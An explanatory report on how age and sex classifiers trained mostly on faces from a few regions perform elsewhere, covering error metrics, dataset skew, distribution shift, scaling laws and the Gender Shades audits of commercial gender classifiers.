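# Demographic classifiers trained on data from a few regions: how well they work elsewhere, and what unlabelled data can correct

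## What demographic classifiers do and where their training data come from

A demographic classifier is a program that predicts a personal attribute, such as age, sex or race, from data about a person. The data may be a photograph, a voice recording, a medical scan, a name or a record of online activity. The output is a category ("female"), a number ("31.4 years") or a yes or no ("over 18"). To train an age classifier, for example, engineers collect many photographs of faces with known ages, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs are close to the true ages. Most training examples come from a few countries, but the finished classifier is often used in many others, where it can be much less accurate. Collecting true ages in each country is slow and expensive.

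Demographic classifiers predict traits such as age and sex from many kinds of input. An age estimator takes a selfie and returns a number such as 27. A neural network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray alone. A name classifier that labels "Andrea" female will be right about most Americans called Andrea but wrong about most Italians with that name. Google infers whether an account holder is a minor from online behaviour such as searches and viewing history, and it brought this system to Malaysia in October 2026 (McConvey, *Google brings age inference to Malaysia*, 2026).

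Demographic classification does not require knowing who the person is. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs an open test of age estimators, distinguishes age estimation from face recognition by the training data. Developers train an age estimator on photographs with known ages, and a face recogniser on pairs of photographs with identity labels. An age estimator can process one image and then delete it.

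Hanaoka and colleagues list uses that range from alcohol sales and advertising screens to estimating the ages of refugees without papers. In 2026 the main use is online age checks, and most of the pressure for them comes from governments. The UK announced in June that social media platforms will have to verify that users are 16 or older, perhaps from early 2027, following Australia's law (Kerns, 2026, *The UK's big new social media ban*). In October the British regulator Ofcom backed four kinds of check for that limit, and many adults will have to pass one too (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media ban*). The four are photo-ID matching, digital identity services, banking information and facial age estimation, compared with seven for a limit of 18, according to the news site VPNLab (2026, *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban*). Meta has also made detailed commitments on age assurance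 in a legal settlement over child safety (Associated Press, 2026, *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids*).

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps in a facial age check. Software finds the face in the frame, and a second component checks that a live person, rather than a printed photograph, is in front of the camera. A model then estimates the person's age, and a rule turns that estimate into a decision. Only the age estimation model is a demographic classifier. The rule is a business or legal choice, so two companies using the same model can have quite different error rates if they choose different rules.

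### Labels, regions and error measures

Labelled data are examples with the true attribute attached, such as a photo of a face with a verified birth date. Unlabelled data lack the attribute. A social network has far more unlabelled than labelled data, because its users post many photos of faces but may have entered a false age at sign-up. The source region is where the labelled data come from, and the target region is where the classifier is used. If a classifier trained on British and American selfies is used to check ages in Indonesia, Britain and the United States are the source and Indonesia is the target.

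The usual score for an age estimator is mean absolute error (MAE). For each person, take the gap between estimated and true age, ignore its direction, and average the gaps:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

If one age estimate is two years too high and another is four years too low, their mean absolute error (MAE) is three years. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the best MAE on a large set of visa photographs from US consulates in Mexico fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years a decade later.

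MAE is a poor guide to how an age check performs, because the result depends on which side of a threshold each estimate falls. With errors of several years, a threshold of exactly 18 would let a lot of 17-year-olds through, so services leave a buffer. The common version for a limit of 18 is Challenge-25, in which the service accepts anyone estimated at 25 or over and asks everyone else for further proof of age. A 17-year-old estimated at 26 is a false positive, because they are accepted despite being under 18. A 22-year-old estimated at 23 is a false negative, because they are old enough but have to produce a document. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people under 18 who are estimated at 25 or over, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people aged 18 or over who are estimated at under 25.

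| True age | Estimated age | Size of error | Outcome under Challenge-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 26 | 9 years | Gets in: false positive |
| 17 | 23 | 6 years | Must show proof: correct |
| 22 | 23 | 1 year | Must show proof: false negative |
| 22 | 31 | 9 years | Gets in: correct |

Among these four invented people, the MAE is 6.25 years and both error rates are 50%. The smallest error in the table causes a failure, while a nine-year error for the other 22-year-old causes none. Even a perfect estimator would send every 18- to 24-year-old for further proof under this rule.

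Raising the challenge age lets fewer minors pass but makes more adults show proof of age. For one algorithm from the British firm Yoti, raising it from 25 to 31 cut the false positive rate from 2.9% to 0.3% and increased the share of adults who had to show proof from 8.2% to 19.9%. These figures are weighted averages, and the weights behind the false positive rates are partly a guess. Hanaoka and colleagues assumed that 60% of 17-year-olds would try to get past a check but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, and they call the model ad hoc. Some weighting is hard to avoid, because a 17-year-old passes for 25 much more easily than a 14-year-old does. For the same reason, the false positive rates of two groups are comparable only if the groups have a similar mix of ages.

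A disparity is a difference in error rates between groups or regions under the same classifier. The direction of the errors matters a great deal. Suppose a model overestimates everyone's age by three years in one region and underestimates it by three years in another. The MAE is three years in both, so it shows no disparity, but teenagers in the first region will pass an age check far more often. Hanaoka and colleagues summarise differences across many groups with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and rises towards 1 as the errors become concentrated in a few groups.

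Studies of sex classification often measure bias with the selection rate, which is the lower group accuracy divided by the higher one. Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, follow earlier work in treating 80% or more as a sign that a developer has brought the bias under control. This threshold still allows a large gap in error rates. Accuracies of 95% for men and 76% for women give a selection rate of exactly 80%, but the error rates are 5% and 24%, a nearly fivefold difference. A useless classifier that is right half the time for both sexes scores 100%. Dong and colleagues therefore count an improvement only when overall accuracy also rises.

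### Why the labels come from so few places

Famous people's faces are the easiest to label by age, because their birth dates are public and can be compared with the date of a photograph. IMDB-WIKI, a set of about 500,000 faces from the film site IMDb and Wikipedia, was labelled this way. According to *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), such photographs are unrepresentative because politicians tend to be older than the public, actors tend to be better-looking, and professional photographers take the pictures. The outlets that publish them, such as newspapers and Wikipedia, also show White people more often. Searching the web by keyword does not fix this, since a query like "Asian boy" may return stereotypes or celebrities.

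Language and location narrow the pool of images further. A team that searches and reads captions in English collects images from English-language sites. Kärkkäinen and Joo cite an estimate that 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a general image collection widely used in computer vision, came from the United States.

Age checks need verified birth dates, which are harder to find. A company that inspects passports or driving licences has a face and a checked age for each customer, but its customers live where it sells. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much this affects commercial models, because NIST tests them as black boxes and does not ask what data they were trained on. The developers' locations offer at most a weak hint, since a firm's training faces may come from elsewhere. Of the 20 developers whose age software NIST had tested by August 2025, 13 gave a European location and four an American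 one; the other three were in Taiwan, China and the United Arab Emirates. None was in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

Governments hold many photographs of faces with verified ages. NIST's test uses around 11 million, taken from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own machines, so the photographs are useful for testing classifiers but can't be used to train them.

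*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW) is the standard example of a skewed set. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues collected its 13,233 images of 5,749 people from news articles on the web to test whether software could tell if two photographs show the same person. Their paper of the same name acknowledges a shortage of dark scenes and side views, but describes the set's range of races and nationalities as broad. Han and Jain later estimated that the set was 77.5% male and 83.5% White, as Buolamwini and Gebru report in *Gender Shades* (2018). The set's maintainers now warn on its home page that it contains very few children, no babies and very few people over 80, and that many ethnicities barely appear. An age checker most needs to be accurate on children, so the shortage of children may matter as much as the shortage of some ethnicities. High scores on LFW, such as the 97.35% that one face recognition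 system reached, do not show how well the software works for people the set hardly includes.

Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace as a corrective, with 108,501 images balanced across seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from a very large public collection of Flickr photographs and sampled 7,125 faces at random, regardless of location, to estimate the racial mix of the pictures from each country. They then adjusted how many images they drew from each country to even out the groups, and stopped drawing from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. By Dong and colleagues' count, FairFace is 53% male and 47% female.

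The labels are the weaker part of the dataset. Three crowd workers judged each face's race, sex and age group, and the researchers kept a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, three more workers judged the image, and the researchers discarded it if they disagreed too. The researchers also used a model to flag doubtful labels, which they rechecked by hand. Nobody in this process knew the people's true ages, so the labels are tolerable for sorting faces into broad age bands but no use for telling 17 from 18. The dataset is also balanced only among people whose pictures reached Flickr and a few other sites, who in many countries are a small and probably unusual part of the population.

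### Region, race and skin tone

When people call a dataset undiverse, they may mean that it lacks variety in region, race or skin tone, which are different things. Race is a social category, and Buolamwini and Gebru point out that racial categories differ between countries and change over time within one. FairFace starts from US Census categories and counts Latino as a race that workers can judge from a face, although Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge that others often treat it as an ethnicity. Skin tone is a physical property, and only one of many that distinguish faces.

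Region predicts skin tone only loosely. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist assigned each person's final type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps from lightest to darkest. Every member from Senegal and Rwanda fell in the darker half of the scale, but 20.8% of South African members fell in the lighter half. Skin tone is also not enough to identify race. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin colour across their seven racial groups and found that it did not distinguish East Asian faces from White ones.

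Researchers disagree about whether to test classifiers by skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because race labels are unstable and because default camera settings suit lighter skin, so darker faces are more often badly exposed. Hanaoka and colleagues refuse to use it. They argue that the Fitzpatrick scale of skin type began as a measure of how easily skin burns, and that nobody can determine it reliably from a digital photograph without knowing the lighting and camera settings. They also expect a neural network to use many features besides colour, including cheekbones, eyelids and lips.

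NIST instead uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and groups countries into six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, Southeast Asia and South Asia. It leaves out the United States, Britain and France, where large-scale immigration makes birthplace a poor indicator of ancestry. The proxy is still coarse, since Nigeria counts as one unit within West Africa even though its largest ethnic group, the Hausa, makes up only about 30% of the population.

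A test by skin tone and a test by birthplace will therefore detect different faults. If a model fails on dark skin because the pictures are underexposed, a skin-tone test should catch it. If it fails on Vietnamese faces because few were in the training data, a test that sorts people into lighter and darker halves could miss it, since some of those faces would be in the same half as Finnish ones. Face recognition, a related technology, gives some evidence for this distinction. Hanaoka and colleagues note that its failures to match two pictures of the same person are related to skin tone through the way skin tone affects photographs, while many algorithms produce more false matches for people born in West Africa and in China, whatever their skin tone. They attribute the second pattern to too few such faces in the training data.

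Most of the regional comparison uses NIST photographs grouped by the subject's birthplace but taken in immigration offices inside the United States, with dedicated cameras, controlled lighting and plain backgrounds. That is a sensible way to isolate differences between faces, but it doesn't cover differences in how photographs are taken in the target region. A teenager in Dhaka taking a selfie for an age check has a different face from the people in the training data, and probably a cheaper phone and worse light as well.

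## How skewed training data produce unequal error rates

Training adjusts a classifier until its average error over the training examples is as low as possible. Every example counts equally in that average, so a region that supplies 5% of the examples has 5% of the weight:

average error = 0.95 × error in region A + 0.05 × error in region B

Lowering the error in region A by one percentage point improves this average as much as lowering it in region B by 19 points. If different settings of the classifier suit A and B, training ends up very close to the one that suits A. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for the result, a low overall error with a high error for a small group.

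Even a representative sample can produce unequal error rates. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that a group making up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a representative sample, and a model will probably still be less reliable for that group. Demographic classifiers are usually trained on less representative data than this, since a country can have a large share of a service's users and almost none of the training faces.

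*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google, 2017) is an early test of the argument across countries. The team estimated where the pictures in two public image sets, Open Images and ImageNet, came from. The United States supplied 32% of the pictures they could place in Open Images, which has nine million pictures, and a larger share of those in ImageNet. China supplied about 1% of each and India about 2%. The team then took published classifiers trained on these two sets and tested them on new pictures. Some of the new pictures came from web pages in 15 countries, and others came from workers in Hyderabad who searched the web for images of communities they identified with.

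Both classifiers were much less likely to recognise the Hyderabad pictures of bridegrooms, and the ImageNet classifier often labelled them chain mail. The Open Images classifier also did worse at recognising women in the Hyderabad pictures, a task close to sex classification. Its confidence was consistently high for American and Australian bridegrooms but varied much more for Ethiopian and Pakistani ones.

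Shankar and colleagues did not retrain either classifier with more Indian or Ethiopian pictures, so their comparison can't establish whether scarce training data caused the higher error rates or whether those pictures were harder for other reasons. They found the test pictures through web search and, for the 15 countries, an image classifier. Both tools may have missed the least familiar pictures, in which case the real gap is larger than the one they measured.

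### A worked example with two regions

Suppose an age check gives every face a score and accepts everyone above a cut-off. In region A, minors score 0 on average and adults score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped spread. Faces in region B look a little older to the classifier, so both averages are 0.5 higher. Each region has as many minors as adults. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then a cut-off c gives:

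FPR = 1 − Φ(c − minors' average)

FNR = Φ(c − adults' average)

| Cut-off | FPR in A | FNR in A | FPR in B | FNR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 in both regions (trained almost only on A) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 1.25 in both regions (equal weight) | 10.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 10.6% |
| 1.0 in A, 1.5 in B | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A classifier trained almost only on A puts the cut-off at 1.0, halfway between A's two averages. In B, that cut-off classifies nearly a third of minors as adults. The overall error rates, 15.9% in A and 18.8% in B, understate this problem because the same offset that makes the classifier accept more minors in B also makes it reject fewer adults.

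Adding a few faces from B changes very little. If 5% of the training examples come from B, the best single cut-off is 1.02, and 30.0% of B's minors still pass. Moving the cut-off from 1.00 to 1.02 lowers the average error by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Giving the two regions equal weight moves the cut-off to 1.25. Fewer of B's minors now pass, but the check turns away 22.7% of A's adults, up from 15.9%. The gap between the regions' false positive rates shrinks only from 15 percentage points to 12. Accuracy is now 83.4% in both regions, so the ratio of their accuracies is 100%, even though minors in B pass more than twice as often as minors in A.

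Rebalancing moved error from one region to the other because a single cut-off can't suit both. The gap closes only with a separate cut-off of 1.5 for B, which requires the classifier to tell the regions apart, either from something in the image or because the service supplies the user's country. Fitting B then no longer increases the error for A, and B's small share of the training data matters much less.

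Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, studied when the mix of groups affects accuracy at all. They compare how a model represents two groups internally, among people with the same true label. Their measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event; it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They train two versions of a model's final layer on data that differ only in the mix of groups. If the distance between the groups is at most ε, they prove that:

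change in one group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

When ε is near zero, the mix hardly matters, since examples from either group are equally useful for both. When ε is larger, the bound is loose. In the two-region example, ε is about 0.2, so the bound allows a change of 39 points, but moving the cut-off from 1.0 to 1.5 raises B's accuracy by only 2.9 points.

Alloula and colleagues also fine-tuned two large radiology models. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by type of procedure or camera view raised accuracy by two or three points. Those models detected disease, whereas an age estimator relies on skin texture and face shape. These may vary by region, so an age estimator could be more sensitive to the demographic mix of its training data.

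Errors can also change who is in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service that retrains on its current users and loses the ones it serves badly. Two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Chance left one group with slightly fewer users, the next model served it slightly worse, and after 500 rounds almost none of its members were left. In an age check, only wrongful rejections would remove people from the data this way, because adults who are turned away may leave, while minors who get in have good reason to stay.

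### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Here x is the input, such as a photograph, and y is the true attribute, such as age. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which probabilities change between the source and target regions.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between the training and target regions, but the relation between input and attribute, P(y | x), stays the same. Different cameras are the usual example. If people in the target region take selfies on cheap phones in poor light, the classifier receives many dim, grainy pictures of a kind that was rare in its training data. A given picture still implies the same range of ages as in the training region, so training on more pictures of this kind would help.

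Label shift is a change in how common each attribute is, P(y), while the appearance of people with that attribute, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, suppose minors and adults in a younger region look the same as in A, but there are three minors for every adult. With the cut-off at 1.0, both error rates stay at 15.9%, because each is calculated within one age group. However, minors now make up 36% of the people who get in, compared with 16% before. To minimise total errors, the cut-off would have to rise to about 1.55.

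Unbalanced labels can also undermine the classifier itself. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained a model to predict patients' sex from pictures of skin lesions, using a training set that was 5% women. They evaluated it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and truth, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (always wrong with full confidence). The model scored 0.001 for men and 0.959 for women, which means it called nearly everyone male.

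Under concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(y | x), differs between regions. Years of outdoor work, strong sun or illness can make a face look older, so the same wrinkles may belong to a typical 45-year-old in one region and a typical 35-year-old in another. Suresh and Guttag call the error of fitting one model to such groups aggregation bias. More photographs from the source region do not help, because they show only that region's relation between wrinkles and age.

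Whether a shift is covariate or concept shift depends on the classifier's inputs. In the two-region example, someone with a score of 1.0 has a 50% chance of being an adult in A but only 27% in B, so this is concept shift for a classifier that uses only the score. If the offset comes from the phones used in B, and the whole image shows which kind of phone took it, this is only covariate shift for a classifier that uses the whole image.

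### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

error of group a = noise(a) + bias(a) + variance(a)

Their definitions use two reference predictions. The optimal prediction is the best anyone could make from the available inputs. The main prediction is what a training method produces on average across many random training samples, or the majority vote when the answer is yes or no. Noise is the error of the optimal prediction. Bias, in a narrower sense than the everyday one, is the gap between the main prediction and the optimal one. Variance is how far individual trained models scatter around the main prediction. The difference in error between two groups is then the sum of the differences in noise, bias and variance.

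Suppose a method estimates age and is scored by squared error. In region B, people whose photographs look identical differ in age with a standard deviation of 3 years, which adds 9 to the error as noise. The method's estimates there average 2 years too high, which adds 4 as bias, and vary between trainings with a standard deviation of 1 year, which adds 1 as variance. The total is 14. In region A, the noise is also 9, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.25, for a total of 9.25. More data with the same regional mix can remove the variance in both regions, but that narrows the gap between them only from 4.75 to 4.

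Each part of the error needs a different remedy. More labelled examples from a group reduce the variance for that group. A more flexible model reduces bias, and so do more examples from B if the bias came from a compromise between regions, as with the cut-off of 1.0. Noise falls only if the classifier gets more information, such as a sharper photograph, a video or a document. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model without extra information can give them equal expected error only by making additional errors for one of them.

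The formula needs an adjustment for yes-or-no answers, because variance reduces the error wherever the majority vote is wrong. Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise is harder to measure because estimates of it depend on assumptions about the data.

Chen and colleagues suggest plotting the gap in error rates between groups against the size of the training set. They did this for a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the difference in false negative rates between men and women by 40%, and they estimated that a difference of about 0.04 would remain with unlimited data. The difference in false positive rates was about 0.08 with the full training set, and they projected that unlimited data of the same kind would not reduce it.

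Small groups don't always have the highest error. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. A group's share of the data affects variance and the compromise between groups, but it doesn't measure how hard that group's cases are to predict.

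### How error falls with a group's own data and with everyone's

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express the effect of sample size as a law with three terms:

error of group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the total from all groups. The constants σ and τ set how much each count matters for the group, and p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink as the data grow. The constant δ is the error from noise and any bias that remains however large the sample.

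Rolf and colleagues illustrate the law with a simple linear model in which two groups share the same slopes but have different baselines. For example, wrinkles might add the same number of years everywhere, while faces in region B have a different baseline. Examples from any region help the model learn the effect of wrinkles, but only labelled examples from B help it learn B's baseline, and the error from estimating that baseline shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g. In the two-region example, B's cut-off is the midpoint between its minors' and adults' average scores. The standard error of the estimated cut-off is 0.22 with 10 labelled minors and 10 adults, and 0.02 with 1,000 of each. A real classifier has to learn far more than one number, so it would need many more faces.

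How much a group's error depends on its own examples rather than on shared data varies by task. In a test with pictures of animals and vehicles, Rolf and colleagues found that error depended almost entirely on a group's own examples. The fitted p for animals was 0.47, so ten times as many animal pictures would cut the first term by about two thirds. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, p was 0.20, so the same increase would cut it by only a little over a third. Pictures of older patients helped the model with younger ones, but pictures of younger patients hardly helped it with older ones.

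Each added example reduces a group's error by less as its sample grows, so the first few thousand examples from a small group help more than the same number from a large one. Rolf and colleagues derive the training mix that minimises average error across the population. If σ is the same for all groups, group g's best share is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of the population should have about 12% of the training examples. Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should therefore give small groups a larger share of the training data than their share of the population.

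Giving more weight to the few existing examples is a weaker substitute for collecting more. If 5% of the training faces come from region B and the rest from region A, each B face needs 19 times the weight of an A face for the regions to count equally, but the classifier still trains on the same few B faces. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped most when a group was very small, and that starting with a better mix of data helped more than weighting.

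The law describes trends better than it guides decisions about which data to collect. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used the result to choose the mix of groups for a set eight times larger. Over ten trials, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The law also assumes that extra data never make results worse. In a set of 16,965 skin images, removing one study that supplied 7,401 of them, all benign, raised the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905 on the other studies. Likewise, another million selfies from the source region might help a target region, do nothing or make results slightly worse.

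### Model design, labels and image capture

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, rejects the idea that a model merely reflects its data and argues that design choices add harm. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, offer some of the most direct evidence. They ran 355 trainings of 29 network designs on two sets of celebrity faces, balanced by gender, and tested how well each network picked out the same person in other photographs. The performance gap between men and women varied widely across designs, and low overall error was only weakly related to a small gap. An automated search then found designs with both lower overall error and a smaller gap than the most accurate standard ones.

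*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities (2022)* compares models trained on one group at a time with a model trained on a mix of groups. In one experiment, the mixed model did worse on the lowest of four income groups than the single-group results predicted, even though the mix was balanced.

Wrong labels can produce a gap that collecting more data labelled the same way will not fix. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings, and collecting more data on women does not help because the ratings are biased. Age labels guessed by crowd workers carry the same risk. If the workers tend to think that teenagers in one region look older than they are, the classifier will learn that mistake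 more precisely with each picture they label.

Image capture also causes unequal error rates. Besides the effect of skin tone on photographs, NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of face recognition results, lists a camera at the wrong height for a tall or short person as a source of missed matches. False matches between different people occur even in good pictures. They arise when one group's similarity scores are higher than another's, the same kind of offset as in the two-region example. This evidence concerns face matching, and age estimators may differ. An audit by skin tone can measure a gap in error rates without showing which of these causes produced it.

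Much of this fits the argument from representation. Dooley and colleagues found gaps in data with plenty of men and women, which leaves open the possibility that imbalance also does harm. Whatever its design, a network can't learn how people in region B look at each age if its training set contains nobody from B. Rolf and colleagues compared weighting methods with changes to the mix of the data and found that its composition had the most consistent influence on accuracy. Image capture is partly a data problem too, since a classifier can learn to read dim selfies if its training set includes enough of them. But if a picture is too dark to show wrinkles, the lost detail adds noise, and more training won't recover it.

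There is evidence that some gaps in error rates do not follow the mix of groups in the training data. Raumanns and colleagues varied the sex and age of the patients in the data used to train a model to detect malignant skin lesions. The gap between the sexes mostly followed the mix, but the model did best on the youngest patients whatever the age mix. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and pigment changes in older skin hide the signs of disease, which would mean the age gap comes from noise in the images.

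Hooker argues that changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker as arguing that fixing bias through data requires developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have reliable labels for them, and that they rarely have both. Region is an easier case than skin tone or ethnicity, because an online service usually knows which country a user is in. However, it usually doesn't know the user's true age.

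## Skin tone and the gender classification audits

*Gender Shades*, the best-known measurement of unequal error rates in demographic classifiers, groups people by skin tone and sex, not by region. In it, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that label a face male or female, which the companies call gender classification. Earlier tests had mostly missed the people for whom such services work worst. In 2015 NIST found that nine classifiers did between 1.8% and 12.5% worse on women's faces than on men's. NIST also compared people from ten places of origin, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. Two other researchers had concluded that ethnicity made no difference, but they had divided people only into Caucasian and non-Caucasian.

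### The test on members of parliament

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing test sets. The US government released IJB-A in 2015 as a geographically diverse collection of 500 public figures. Adience, from 2014, was for age and gender classification. One of the researchers gave each person a Fitzpatrick skin type from a single picture, and they counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women.

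Gender Shades built its own test set from official portraits of members of parliament, which had steady lighting and little variation in pose. To get similar numbers of men and women and a range of skin tones, it chose countries by the share of women in parliament. It used Rwanda, which ranked first in the world; Iceland, Finland and Sweden, from the several Nordic countries in the top ten; and Senegal and South Africa, the next African countries in the ranking. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each member's sex from name, title and appearance, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Of the 1,270 members, 44.6% were women and 46.4% were darker-skinned.

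The three services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier work had found that face recognition systems developed in Western and Asian countries each did better on faces from their own populations. They ran the tests in April and May 2017.

| Service | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
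|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Each figure is the share of a group that the service mislabelled. Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally be the share of "female" answers that are wrong, but their figures only add up as shares of each group. IBM's service mislabelled about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women and one of some 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set but 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors, depending on the service.

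The older test sets would have hidden most of this. If IBM's service had the same error rate for each group on IJB-A as on the parliamentarians, its overall error would be about 5% instead of 12.1%, because IJB-A has so many lighter-skinned men.

Of the three services, Face++ had the lowest error on darker-skinned men and almost the highest on darker-skinned women. This looks like the offset in the two-region example. If its scores for darker faces are all a little too far towards "male", a different cut-off for those faces would correct much of the problem. It would help less for Microsoft and IBM, because both also mislabelled many more darker than lighter men. Customers could not have changed the cut-off themselves. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter faces and mostly between 0.75 and 1 for darker-skinned women.

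### The 2018 re-test and what the vendors changed

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, to 1.5% for Microsoft, about 4% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 points.

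Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini take these higher error rates as a sign that naming companies leads them to improve. It probably does, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison can't show whether they improved more slowly than the named companies or started with higher error rates.

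IBM and Microsoft both attributed their improvement to better training data. Neither published what the new data contained, and either could also have changed the model or the training method. Some of the gain may also be specific to this test. The companies did not have the set of parliamentarians' photos, but the published description was detailed enough for them to rebuild it, and IBM did. On its own copy, IBM reported an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the figure in the re-test. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers in which its service had at least 99% confidence, which excluded many of the hardest faces.

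IBM built a more varied dataset, Diversity in Faces, from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to this use. The company left the face recognition market in 2020.

### Were there too few dark faces in the training data?

The 2017 results are usually explained by a lack of darker-skinned faces in the services' training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could not check this because none of the companies disclosed that data. IJB-A and Adience are test sets, so their skew toward lighter skin shows only that developers could have overlooked the problem.

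Skin tone is also hard to separate from other differences in the set of parliamentarians. Among the European members 96.9% were lighter-skinned, and among the African members 86.2% were darker-skinned, so comparing skin tones is almost the same as comparing the two continents. The comparison also partly reflects differences in the photographs, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose and lighting than those from Rwanda and Senegal.

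To control for differences in photography, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African parliament separately. Its 437 members had portraits of consistent quality and the widest range of skin tones of any parliament in the set. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of them and nobody else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of them and IBM 33.1%, and neither mislabelled more than 5.7% of any other group. The control is decent, but the sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. All three services labelled every one of them correctly, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

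Limiting the comparison to South Africa does not control for ancestry, because skin tone is also correlated there with face shape, hair and how women and men usually present themselves. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge this and suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial geometry or "gender display norms" that were rare in the training data.

### Changing skin tone and nothing else

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these factors in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Most of them worked at IBM, and they mainly tested IBM's classifier. They rebuilt the parliamentarian set with 1,204 portraits and sorted the members by hand into dark- and light-skinned. In August 2018 the classifier labelled 82.5% of the dark-skinned women correctly and at least 98.5% of every other group. The 17.5% error for dark-skinned women is close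 to the 17.0% found in the re-test that month.

The researchers then edited the portraits. A digital picture can be split into one channel for brightness and two for colour, and light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. One method added a constant to the brightness to bring the skin to a new typical level. The other, optimal transport, reshaped the whole spread of brightness values to match a target face while changing the picture as little as possible, and the results looked more natural. The service gave each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with the cut-off at 0.5, and the researchers compared the scores before and after the edit.

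When dark-skinned women's skin was lightened, 86.6% of their scores changed by no more than 0.1 with the first method, and 76.6% did with the second. Darkening light-skinned women's skin had even less effect, and of 296 women, the service newly mislabelled none with the first method and two with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

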